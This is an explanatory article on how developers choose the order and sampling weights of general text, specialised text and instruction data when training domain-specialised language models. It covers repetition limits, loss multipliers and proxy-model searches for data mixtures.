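# Order and sampling weights when mixing pre-training text and instruction data in domain-specialised language models

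## Pre-training text, instruction data and what it means to mix them

A domain-specialised language model is one that its developers have adapted to a single field, such as medicine, law or finance. Instead of building one from scratch, most teams take a general model and train it further on some combination of general text (documents on all subjects, mostly from the web), specialised text (documents from the field, such as textbooks or court rulings) and instruction data (pairs of a request and a good answer). Each body of data that a team treats as one unit is called a source. The team has to decide how much of the training each source gets, and when. For a long time developers chose the amounts by trial and error or by simple rules, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

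### Learning from a stream of tokens

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is then one long prediction exercise. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The next-word loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

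loss at position *t* = −log *p*(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

Suppose a pharmacology textbook contains the sentence "Warfarin raises the risk of bleeding". If the model gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.5 after the first five words, the loss at that point is about 0.7. If it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out how a small change to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would lower that average, makes the change, and moves to the next batch. In *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a Chinese medical model on batches of 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or roughly half a million tokens for each adjustment.

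Pre-training text needs no labelling, because the text itself contains the right answers. The model learns grammar, facts, tone and bad habits all in this way. Each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one and lowers the loss on the current batch. Nothing in the loss preserves what the model learned from earlier batches.

### Documents and instruction data

A pre-training document is plain text, and every token in it counts towards the loss. A model trained only on such documents continues whatever text it is given. Given a medical question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer, since exam papers list one question after another.

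Instruction data teaches the model to answer instead. To move the Chinese legal model LuWen from completing text to holding a conversation, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*) put the prefix "Human:" before each request and "Assistant:" before each response. Developers usually also multiply the loss on the request's tokens by zero and the loss on the answer's tokens by one, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did for HuatuoGPT-II, so the model learns to write answers but not questions. The loss is otherwise calculated as it is for documents.

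LuWen and HuatuoGPT-II were both trained on far more documents than instruction data. LuWen used 200 gigabytes of documents and 100,000 instruction pairs, while HuatuoGPT-II used 5.25 million medical text fragments and 142,000 patient questions answered by GPT-4. This imbalance reflects a belief that documents supply knowledge and instruction data teaches the model how to use it in conversation. In a small check, Chen, Wang and colleagues added 120,000 extra items of fine-tuning data to a reduced training set, and scores on two tracks of a Chinese pharmacist exam fell by 1.6 and 2.0 points. Adding the same number of items from the medical corpus instead raised them by 0.7 and 2.5 points. These changes are small and come from only two exam papers. ChatGPT had also rewritten the corpus items as questions and answers, so the check compares two kinds of content more than two formats.

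### The usual route to a specialised model

The standard recipe has three steps. In general pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. In continued pre-training, it then does the same on new documents, usually specialised ones. In supervised fine-tuning, it is finally trained on instruction data.

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the base model for Code Llama, a programming model, was trained on 2 trillion general tokens. Its developers then added 500 billion tokens of mostly code, and one version was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of mostly Python. In medicine, the continued pre-training corpus for *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a model that handles text and images, contained about 640 billion tokens. After general pre-training, a Japanese finance project, *Constructing Synthetic Instruction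 Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026), used a filtered corpus of financial web text and then instruction pairs. According to *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026), starting from a general model gives a better specialised model than training from scratch with the same amount of compute.

Organisations with a small private dataset often skip the middle step and fine-tune a ready-made model. The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, call this the conventional recipe and dispute that it is the cheapest.

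On the full route, the data changes abruptly twice. It switches first from general to specialised text, and later from documents to request-and-answer pairs, at which point the loss also stops counting part of each item. Chen, Wang and colleagues object to the recipe mainly because of these two shifts, which can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

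Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, measured forgetting by fine-tuning a model and then computing its next-word loss on general web text kept out of training. A rise in this loss means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text. Borodin and colleagues used test scores instead. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures of mathematics and general text that were 0, 40, 80 or 100 per cent mathematics. A larger share of mathematics improved the mathematics scores and typically lowered the scores on general language tasks.

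The common remedy is replay, which means mixing earlier data, usually general text, into the later specialised training. LuWen's developers used 80 per cent general text and 20 per cent legal text in continued pre-training to preserve the model's general abilities. Much smaller amounts of replay can also help. In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), where the facts to remember came from biographies, a replay share of 10 per cent was enough for the model to keep a substantial part of its earlier knowledge.

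### Why developers began to merge the stages

Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed one-stage adaptation partly because of forgetting and partly because of the labour of tuning separate stages. Each stage has its own batch size, learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and warm-up period, and a choice in one stage alters what works in the next. One-stage adaptation combines the stages in a single run, with the documents rewritten as question-and-answer pairs and the emphasis moving gradually from medical knowledge to conversation.

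Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more theoretical argument in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They point out that pre-training and fine-tuning already share a single loss and differ mainly in the data. On this view, a stage is just a period in which one source has all the weight, and developers are free to let the periods overlap, though a shared loss does not make every overlap useful.

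Many recent pipelines end with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each. The HuatuoGPT group has since gone further in merging stages, and its latest model goes straight from a base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) again give the shifts between stages as part of the reason. With 20,000 training samples, their method scored 67.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, 2.7 points above supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This is evidence for removing a stage, but it has little bearing on how to mix documents with instruction data, because the comparison involved no documents.

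### How much, and when

The first choice is the mixture weight of each source, the fraction of training tokens that comes from it. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues calls a mixture static if the weights stay the same throughout training and dynamic if they change.

A related quantity is the number of sampling epochs, the average number of times the model reads each token of a source during the run. It follows from the weight:

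sampling epochs = (total training tokens × weight) ÷ (tokens in the source)

A source with a lower weight in the mixture can still go through more epochs. *UltraBERT* (2026), a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, takes 44.1 per cent of its training tokens from its main web collection and 0.2 per cent from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Yet it passes over the web text 1.17 times and over Stack Exchange 2.33 times, because the Stack Exchange dataset is very small.

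The second choice is the order, which can vary while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a team wants to train a medical model on 1,000 million tokens. It has 800 million tokens of web text, 50 million of medical textbooks and 25 million of doctor-patient questions with answers. It sets the weights at 80, 15 and 5 per cent, so the model reads the web text once, the textbooks three times and the questions twice. The team could arrange these same tokens in any of the following ways, shown as millions of tokens of web text, textbooks and questions in each quarter of the run.

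| Part of the run | Shuffled | Sequential | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 200 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 250 / 0 / 0 | 250 / 0 / 0 |
| Second quarter | 200 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 250 / 0 / 0 | 230 / 20 / 0 |
| Third quarter | 200 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 250 / 0 / 0 | 200 / 45 / 5 |
| Fourth quarter | 200 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 50, then 150, then 50 | 120 / 85 / 45 |

All three runs use the same totals of 800, 150 and 50. In the shuffled run, every batch has about the same mix, and the model still trains on web pages at the last step. The sequential run is a small version of the usual route, with both abrupt changes in the final fifth of training. The gradual run also moves from general to specialised text and from documents to conversation, but it includes some web text until the end, which amounts to built-in replay. Only the order differs between the runs, so it is the cause of any difference between the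 finished models.

*Beyond Repetition* (2025) compares three orders of training on a corpus and a simplified version of it, rewritten paragraph by paragraph. One model is trained on the two interleaved, another on the simplified version first and a third on the simplified version last. All three are trained on the same paragraphs for the same number of steps.

Real projects combine blending and sequencing. LuWen's developers shuffled legal and general text together, then trained on the mixture after the base model's original pre-training and before the instruction pairs. Almost all specialised models start from a base model already trained on general text, so the largest ordering decision, to put general text first, has already been made.

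A curriculum originally meant an order from easy to hard, which *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) still describes as the classic form. The term now covers any deliberate order, including general before specialised data. Midtraining is a phase between pre-training and fine-tuning that mixes specialised or instruction data with general text. Liu and colleagues define it as normally longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pre-training, and they reserve "continued pre-training" for the extreme case with no general text. By this definition, LuWen's second stage, with 80 per cent general text, was midtraining, though its developers call it continual pre-training. Two papers that compare "continued pre-training" with something else may therefore mean different things by the term, so it helps to check the share of general text in each.

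### What the evidence has to settle

A hallucination is a fluent answer that states something false or unsupported, and developers have linked it to data order. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In a medical model, a hallucination could be an invented dose, and the HuatuoGPT-II developers warned against using their model for medical advice partly for this reason. They also gave hallucination as a reason for their ordering, arguing that training on instruction data before documents is like attempting exercises without having studied the textbook, which leads to guessing.

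This appealing analogy may or may not describe what happens inside a neural network. A test would have to compare models trained on the same tokens in different orders and count their false answers, since exam scores alone would not be enough.

The other questions are more ordinary. How many times can training repeat a small specialised source before the repetition stops helping? Can experts rank sources well enough by judgement, or does a measured search find better weights? With the weights fixed, does order noticeably change the finished model, and does a gradual blend work better than an abrupt switch? A team that controls its own pre-training must also decide whether to hold back its specialised text until the general training is over or add a little of it from the start.

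## From a source's weight to how often the model reads it

Because a source's sampling epochs equal its weight times the run's total tokens, divided by the source's size, even a modest weight can make a small source repeat many times. Suppose a team trains a medical model from scratch on 1,000 billion tokens, with these sources and weights:

| Source | Tokens available | Weight | Tokens drawn | Sampling epochs |
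|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2,000 billion | 97% | 970 billion | 0.49 |
| Encyclopedia | 5 billion | 2% | 20 billion | 4 |
| Medical textbooks | 1 billion | 1% | 10 billion | 10 |

By the end of the run, the model has read less than half of the web text but has gone through the textbooks ten times. The textbooks have a weight of 1 per cent, whereas a weight in proportion to their size would have been 0.05 per cent, enough for half a pass. The team can also use the formula to find the weight for a chosen number of passes. Four passes over the textbooks, for example, would need a weight of 0.4 per cent. These pass counts are averages, so if the software picks documents at random each time, an average of ten passes will include some chapters that come up six times and others that come up fourteen.

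### The epochs published for GPT-3 and LLaMA

Two papers made such figures a common reference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) listed the sources of OpenAI's GPT-3, and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) did the same for Meta's LLaMA models.

| Model | Source | Weight | Sampling epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Common Crawl (web) | 60% | 0.44 |
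| | WebText2 (web) | 22% | 2.9 |
| | Books1 | 8% | 1.9 |
| | Books2 | 8% | 0.43 |
| | Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA (1,400 billion tokens) | Common Crawl (web) | 67% | 1.10 |
| | C4 (web) | 15% | 1.06 |
| | GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 0.64 |
| | Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| | Books | 4.5% | 2.23 |
| | arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| | Stack Exchange | 2% | 1.03 |

GitHub, Wikipedia and books each have a weight of 4.5 per cent in LLaMA's training mix, but the model makes far fewer passes over GitHub because that collection is about four times as large as either of the others. The epochs reported for LLaMA apply only to the two largest models. The two smaller ones trained on 1,000 billion tokens at the same weights, which works out at 1.75 passes over Wikipedia. The GPT-3 figures are slightly inconsistent, since the formula gives the printed value of 0.44 for Common Crawl but 3.5 for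 WebText2, where the paper has 2.9. Rounding cannot explain that gap.

All these numbers reflect the developers' choices. Brown and colleagues drew more often on the sources they "view as higher-quality" and accepted a little overfitting in return, meaning that the model begins to memorise particular documents and predicts new ones less well. Their description of the data includes no comparison with other weights. Touvron and colleagues added C4 because a more diverse set of web collections had improved performance in exploratory runs, but they report no test of whether 2.23 passes over the books were better than one or five.

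Such tests were feasible at the time. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's researchers compared seven combinations of web text, books and news for their model Gopher, and kept one that did well on all four of their test sets. But they set Wikipedia's weight by rule, at 2 per cent, so that the model would read it once in full. Meta's practice had changed by *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training several small models on each candidate mixture to predict how a large one would perform. By then LLaMA's sampling weights had become, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models*, "an important reference" for general models, and the HuatuoGPT-II developers had started from LLaMA's epoch counts before re-ranking the sources for medicine.

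### What another pass is worth

The tenth reading of a textbook teaches a model less than the first. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much less by training about 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, on datasets that they repeated whole. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss on unseen text was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. They then fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much as the repeated text:

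effective tokens = *U* + *U* × 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first reading, and 15 is the fitted constant. For a billion tokens of textbooks, four passes are equivalent to about 3.7 billion fresh tokens, ten passes to 7.8 billion and forty passes to 14.9 billion. More repetition cannot raise the total above 16 billion. Many developers concluded from this work that four epochs on the same data are nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh data.

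In the formula, the value of a further pass shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. In practice, further passes can make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise midway through training in runs of 44 epochs, which the formula did not predict.

They repeated everything the model read, whereas a specialised source is normally mixed with fresh general text, which raises the limit on repetition considerably. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce source, such as German text or mathematics, with abundant general text. Loss on the scarce source was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes, depending on the model, the dataset and the length of the run. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the general text, which keeps supplying new material and so limits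 memorisation. The number of passes determined when loss began to rise, however a run reached that number, so the same weight could be safe for a large source and harmful for a small one.

They also found that training on a larger source gave a lower loss than making more passes over a smaller one. When they repeated only the best 1 per cent of a web collection, as ranked by a quality filter, the loss was 2.80 after 30 billion training tokens. With a wider band of slightly lower quality, from the 90th to the 99th percentile, it was 2.33.

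Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found lower numbers that differ by field. They mixed one specialised source at a time into web text and had the model read it one to seven times. Because the length of the run was fixed, every extra pass displaced some web text. Loss on unseen text from the source was lowest at 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for both Wikipedia and medical text. Fields in which the model reached a lower loss tolerated more repetition. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute this to noise, arguing that the model can learn for longer from text with less random detail before it starts to memorise. The correlation is strong, at −0.94, but it rests on only four fields. When the learning rate began to fall early in the run, repetition became harmful after fewer passes.

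In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) found that a 520-million-parameter model had the lowest loss with 8 passes over biomedical text from PubMed and 12 over case law. The specialised source supplied 80 per cent of the tokens, and each extra pass made the run longer instead of displacing other data. An 80-million-parameter model did best with more passes, and using its best counts for the larger model raised the loss by 0.85 for PubMed and 2.49 for case law. A rise of 2.49 means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token is twelve times lower.

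The two studies seem to disagree on model size because their runs differed in length. Li, Gu and colleagues found that larger models tolerate slightly more repetition, but they gave every model the same number of training tokens per parameter, more than 100, so larger models had longer runs and more fresh text. When they fixed the amount of data instead, the best number of passes also fell with model size. Wang and Kanamori's best PubMed run had only about two tokens per parameter. The two medical results, 3 to 4 passes and 8 passes, therefore give a reasonable starting range, though both come from pre-training small models from scratch, not from continued pre-training of a large one.

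Tuning weights on short trial runs can also give the wrong answer. In the worked example above, a trial of 100 billion tokens at the same weights would read the textbooks once, while the full run reads them ten times. The trial will therefore favour a weight that is too high. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed about 120 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or PubMed abstracts with web text and looked for the best weight in runs of different lengths. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best Wikipedia weight in the shortest trial, a sixteenth the length of the full run, differed by 85 percentage points from the best weight in the full run.

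Their remedy is to shrink the specialised source by the same factor as the run, so the factor cancels in the epoch formula and the number of passes stays the same. This cut the error to 10 points, but for a model of 30 million parameters the single shrunken trial gave the worse prediction. Ordinary trials can also work if a team runs two of different lengths and extrapolates from them. For the largest model this brought the error on Wikipedia down to 9 points, but the two trials used 19 per cent of the full run's tokens, compared with about 6 per cent for the shrunken trial.

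All these studies looked for the lowest loss on the specialised source. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested what repetition does to the rest of the model. They took 10 per cent of the training tokens from a pool of repeated documents and the rest from documents that the model read once, then measured the loss on unseen text of the same general kind. They kept the 10 per cent fixed and varied the number of passes by changing the size of the pool. As in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), a moderate amount of repetition did the most harm. For a 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 155 passes over 4.5 million tokens. The loss rose by only a few per cent, but at that stage of training even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of compute. The worst run ended up no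 better than a run without repetition that had used two-thirds of the compute.

The most damaging number of passes fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters. Extending the fitted line to a model of 7 billion parameters gives about 8 passes, which is far more realistic in practice than reading a textbook 155 times. However, a model of that size is twenty times larger than the largest in the experiment, and Chudnovsky and colleagues caution against treating the line as exact for very large models. Li, Gu and colleagues also found that one, two or four passes over mathematics made little difference to the loss on news and scientific papers, as long as the total share of mathematics stayed the same. Whether eight or ten passes are equally harmless in a large model remains open.

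### A weight below which the model learns almost nothing

When a source teaches facts, giving it a low weight can do much worse than waste some of it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented hundreds of thousands of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could know these facts only by memorising them. Each time a biography came up in training, they shuffled its five sentences and picked a wording for each from five templates. The rest of the training data was educational web text. To test a model, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthplace is", and counted the exact completions.

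A 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, recalled almost nothing at weights up to 25 per cent. Its recall began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies still had near-zero recall at a weight of 30 per cent, but reached 80 per cent recall at a weight of 40 per cent. At a fixed weight, recall jumped in the same way as model size increased. Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in the weight.

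Longer training did not make up for a low weight. When the researchers extended the smaller model's run at a 20 per cent weight to 512 billion tokens, recall stayed near zero, although by the epoch formula the model had read each biography about 3,000 times. (The paper gives 3,000 for the larger model and 200 for the smaller, apparently having swapped them.) At a weight of 40 per cent, about 400 readings were enough for the same model's recall to start rising sharply. The number of sampling epochs therefore does not predict by itself what a model will remember, because the share of the training stream that each fact makes up also matters.

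Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole stream, so the model uses its capacity where it lowers that average most. A fact that comes up rarely contributes little to the average, so using the same capacity to predict web text slightly better lowers it more. All the biographies come up equally often, so as their weight rises they become worth storing at about the same point, and recall jumps. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so learning more of it lowers the loss less, and the facts become worth storing at a lower weight. The threshold weight is proportional to *S* ÷ *M*^(1+α), where *S* is the number of facts, *M* is the size of the model, and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the web text and measured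 1.15.

Since *S* is in the numerator, discarding part of the source should help. With 1.28 million biographies at a weight of 20 per cent, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing. When the researchers kept a random quarter of the biographies at the same total weight, the model recalled 23.5 per cent of the full set, nearly all of what it had been shown. Recall rose to 39.8 per cent when they kept 56 per cent of the biographies, but fell back to almost zero when they kept 62.5 per cent. Restating facts in a compact form also works, because each fact then takes fewer tokens and comes up more often. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding short entries with only name, birth date and occupation multiplied the number of facts learned by up to 20.

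Random biographies are an extreme case. Facts in a medical textbook vary in difficulty, partly follow from one another and often also appear in the web text, so Gu and colleagues expect a less abrupt transition in mixed real-world sources. Still, the result is a reason to test recall directly before giving a large specialised source a weight of a few per cent in a small model's training mix, and to consider cutting the source down to its most important material.

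### Drawing a source more often or multiplying its loss

Raising a source's weight makes the model read more of it and makes its errors count for more in each adjustment of the parameters. A developer can get the second effect without the first by multiplying the source's loss. Suppose medical text makes up 10 per cent of every batch. Doubling its weight to 20 per cent doubles its sampling epochs and leaves less room for web text. Doubling its loss instead keeps the token stream unchanged but makes the medical errors count twice as much. The HuatuoGPT-II developers applied the same idea within single items by leaving requests out of the loss.

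In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every run used 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics, a ratio of 7 to 1. They scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge text first, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
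| Mathematics first, then knowledge text | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixed throughout, equal loss multipliers | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed throughout, mathematics loss doubled relative to knowledge | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| Mixed throughout, multipliers set automatically | 32.24 | 39.80 |

Doubling the relative loss on mathematics added almost 11 points on GSM8K without lowering the knowledge score. Multipliers well above two raised the mathematics score further but eventually cost knowledge. Finding the right value this way takes a full training run for each candidate, so Li, Zhang and colleagues devised a rule, which they call LARE, that sets the multipliers during a single run:

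1. All multipliers stay at one while the learning rate warms up, which took 20,000 steps in this experiment.
2. At each step the program computes the average loss on each source before any multiplier, and folds it into a running average. It also keeps track of each source's share of the tokens that count towards the loss.
3. Each source gets a raw score of one divided by the square root of its running average loss.
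4. The program divides every raw score by the average score, weighted by the sources' shares, so that the multipliers average one and the overall size of the loss stays about the same.
5. The results become the multipliers for the next step.

If the running loss were 2.5 on knowledge text and 0.5 on mathematics, the raw scores would be 0.63 and 1.41. With shares of seven-eighths and one-eighth, the weighted average is 0.73, and dividing each score by it gives multipliers of 0.87 and 1.94. In the actual run, the multiplier for mathematics settled at about 2.3 times the one for knowledge text.

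The rule gives more emphasis to the source that the model already predicts better because that source's adjustments should be less noisy. In a simplified classification problem, Li, Zhang and colleagues show that the random part of each adjustment grows with the square root of the loss, so dividing by that square root evens out the noise between sources. They present this as motivation for the rule, not as a law of language models.

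In a longer run of 240 billion tokens, with code added to the mixture, the rule beat equal multipliers on all five tests, by 7.84 points on average. GSM8K rose from 29.72 to 46.78, and MATH, a harder mathematics test, from 15.8 to 24.8. Two programming tests gained between 5 and 7 points, and the knowledge score gained only 0.83. Most results come from a single run per setting, so the gain in knowledge could be chance, but the gains in mathematics and code look too large for that.

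A medical or legal team mostly wants knowledge from its specialised text, and the experiments did not include a source of that kind. The rule might even put such a source at a disadvantage. If dense clinical prose has a higher loss than the web text in the mixture, LARE will give it a smaller multiplier, even if the team considers it the most important source.

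## Choosing the weights: expert judgement and measured search

A rule like LARE calculates each source's weight from the loss alone. The HuatuoGPT-II developers instead relied on human judgement, starting from choices made by Meta's engineers, which medical experts then corrected.

### How HuatuoGPT-II ranked its documents

Chen, Wang and colleagues ranked four types of medical document by quality: web pages, research literature, encyclopedias and books. They based the ranking on the number of epochs for which LLaMA sampled comparable sources, taking a higher number as a sign of better data. Their first ranking, from lowest to highest, was web pages, literature, books and encyclopedias. After consulting medical experts, they decided that books were more important and moved them above encyclopedias.

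In HuatuoGPT-II, a source's rank affects when the model reads its documents but not how often, since the model reads every document three times. A priority formula uses the ranking to put low-ranked sources first, because the developers wanted the model to move from text with little knowledge in it to text with a lot. Books therefore come last among the documents, just before the instruction data. In LLaMA, the same figures described only how often each source was repeated.

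LLaMA's pass counts are also weak evidence of quality. Books and Wikipedia had the same weight, and Wikipedia got more passes only because its collection is about a tenth smaller. The medical experts were therefore overruling a difference caused by collection size, since Meta's developers had expressed no preference for encyclopedias over books. The figures also give no reason to rank literature above web pages, because both got 1.06 passes. Chen, Wang and colleagues do not explain how they broke the tie. If they had used LLaMA's larger web collection, which got 1.10 passes, web pages would have ranked above literature.

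Their test of the schedule does not isolate the experts' change, because it varied only β, the setting that controls how strictly one source follows another, and kept the ranking as it was. Isolating the change would take two models that differ only in the positions of books and encyclopedias. The 7-billion-parameter model took about four days to train on eight GPUs, so a run on 5 per cent of the data, which the developers used for other comparisons, would take perhaps five hours. But swapping two neighbouring sources may change scores by less than the one or two points by which such small runs differ anyway.

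Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SampleMix*, offer some indirect support for the experts. They had GPT-4o score 420,000 documents from 0 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, credibility and richness of knowledge, and trained a small model to imitate the scores. The documents came from an open dataset with the same seven kinds of source as LLaMA's training data. Scientific papers and books scored well, but a substantial part of Wikipedia scored poorly, often because the articles were very short, incomplete or badly extracted. This agrees with placing books above encyclopedias and literature above web pages. However, the scores are still judgements, though automated, and they concern general documents. A team with medical textbooks and a well-edited medical encyclopedia might find a much smaller difference between the two.

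### Letting doctors choose the sources

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose the training data for the Apollo medical models, which cover six languages, after long discussions with doctors and medical students. They settled on six kinds of high-quality material: books, papers, encyclopedias, doctor-patient dialogues, examinations and clinical guidelines. They added medical web text to imitate what students learn outside their courses, along with general, mathematical and programming instruction data. Doctors also helped to check the quality of the sources. The team chose not to translate medical data from one language to another, partly because effective drugs, habits of expression and taboos differ between communities.

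The developers chose the sources carefully but gave every document the same priority. The model read each document once, so a document's weight depended on its size.

| Document source | Tokens (millions) | Share of document tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 886.7 | 43% |
| Books | 413.8 | 20% |
| Papers | 349.0 | 17% |
| Encyclopedias | 226.2 | 11% |
| Dialogues | 149.1 | 7% |
| Clinical guidelines | 29.6 | 1.4% |

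Web text, the only document source not on the experts' list, became the largest. Guidelines, which tell doctors what to do in a given case, have the smallest share because there are few of them. A doctor setting the weights by hand might well have repeated them several times in the training data. Apollo therefore shows how experts can select sources but gives little guidance on how much of each to use.

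### Searching with small models

The measured alternative is to try many mixtures and see which works best. Since no team can afford hundreds of large models, the search uses small ones, which developers call proxy models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, describe a procedure on which much later work builds:

1. A program draws several hundred random mixtures. The draws follow the sizes of the sources, so a tiny source rarely gets a huge weight, but they vary enough to include extreme mixtures.
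2. One small model trains on each mixture. The main experiment used 512 models, each reading a billion tokens drawn from 17 sources.
3. The developers measure every finished model on something they want to improve. Liu, Zheng and colleagues chose the loss on unseen web text.
4. They fit a regression, which here is a large set of decision trees that predicts this loss from the 17 weights.
5. The regression predicts the loss for up to a million new mixtures, which takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor.
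6. The developers average the 100 mixtures with the best predictions and train the large model on the result.

A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens of this mixture, averaged 47.3 on 14 language tests. The dataset creators' hand-chosen weights gave 45.1. However, training on web text alone gave 46.8, so that simple rule would have captured most of the gain.

The search also found that a model's loss on ordinary web text predicted its test scores better than its loss on Wikipedia did. The developers had expected Wikipedia to be the best predictor because it is a high-quality source and many tests draw on it. Surprisingly, in the simpler linear version of the regression, a collection of philosophy papers seemed to improve the language model's predictions on every other source.

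In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health and history, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. To search for the best weights, they trained 512 models of 50 million parameters for each classification, each model on 1 billion tokens. One set of 512 runs took about 360 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, or about 42 minutes per model. When they combined the best topic and format weights, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6 on nine tests, compared with 51.6 for the original web mixture.

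The best mixture depended heavily on the test. For MMLU, the search raised science and technology from 4 to 26 per cent of the mixture and health from 6.5 to 14 per cent. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it cut both and raised home and hobbies from 6 to 16.5 per cent. A medical team that searched for the best HellaSwag score would reduce the share of health text in its mixture. Wettig and colleagues found that the predicted mixture changed with the random seed, and they added a penalty that kept it closer to the original proportions.

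### Fewer trials and limits on repetition

Later work has made the search cheaper. For the Olmo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, replaced the decision trees with a formula that they fitted separately for each test:

predicted loss = *c* + exp(*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*p*ₘ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the weights of the *m* sources, and the trial runs determine *c* and the *a* values. If a source has a strongly negative *a*, raising its weight lowers the loss on that test. With *m* + 1 unknowns, a search needs at least *m* + 1 runs. In experiments with 6 to 24 sources, three times that many runs came close to the best mixture found. That is 75 runs instead of 512 for 24 topics, and 18 runs for a team with five sources.

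Chen, Murray and colleagues also limit repetition, which RegMix does not account for. They choose a maximum number of passes and use the epoch formula to convert it into an upper limit on each source's weight. The search gave more weight to useful topics such as software development when the limit was loose, and to other topics such as literature when it was tight. The search worked better when they applied the limit only to the final mixture, probably because the trial mixtures then covered a wider range.

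Released models have also used measured weights. In *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a 1-billion-parameter Meta model for phones. They ran one simulation over the whole dataset instead of training many proxy models, estimated how much each sample lowered the loss on every source, and converted these effects into fixed weights. Educational web text received 89.75 per cent and Wikipedia 1.02 per cent. If the weights are shares of tokens, the 1,400-billion-token run went through Wikipedia about four times and the scientific papers about 0.7 times. LLaMA's unmeasured weights had favoured Wikipedia in the same way.

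### Changing the weights during training

A RegMix search produces one set of weights for the whole run, but the most useful mixture may change as the model learns. In continued pre-training, for example, a model may need a larger share of general text once it starts to forget.

In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small separate network to choose the mixture as training proceeds. They generated 384 random sequences of mixtures and trained a proxy model on each. After every change of mixture, they measured how much probability the proxy gave to the correct answers on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The agent, a network of 2.1 million parameters, learned from these records by reinforcement learning, with a method that penalises over-optimistic estimates for mixtures the records do not cover. In a real run, the agent receives the past mixtures and test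 results and outputs the next mixture.

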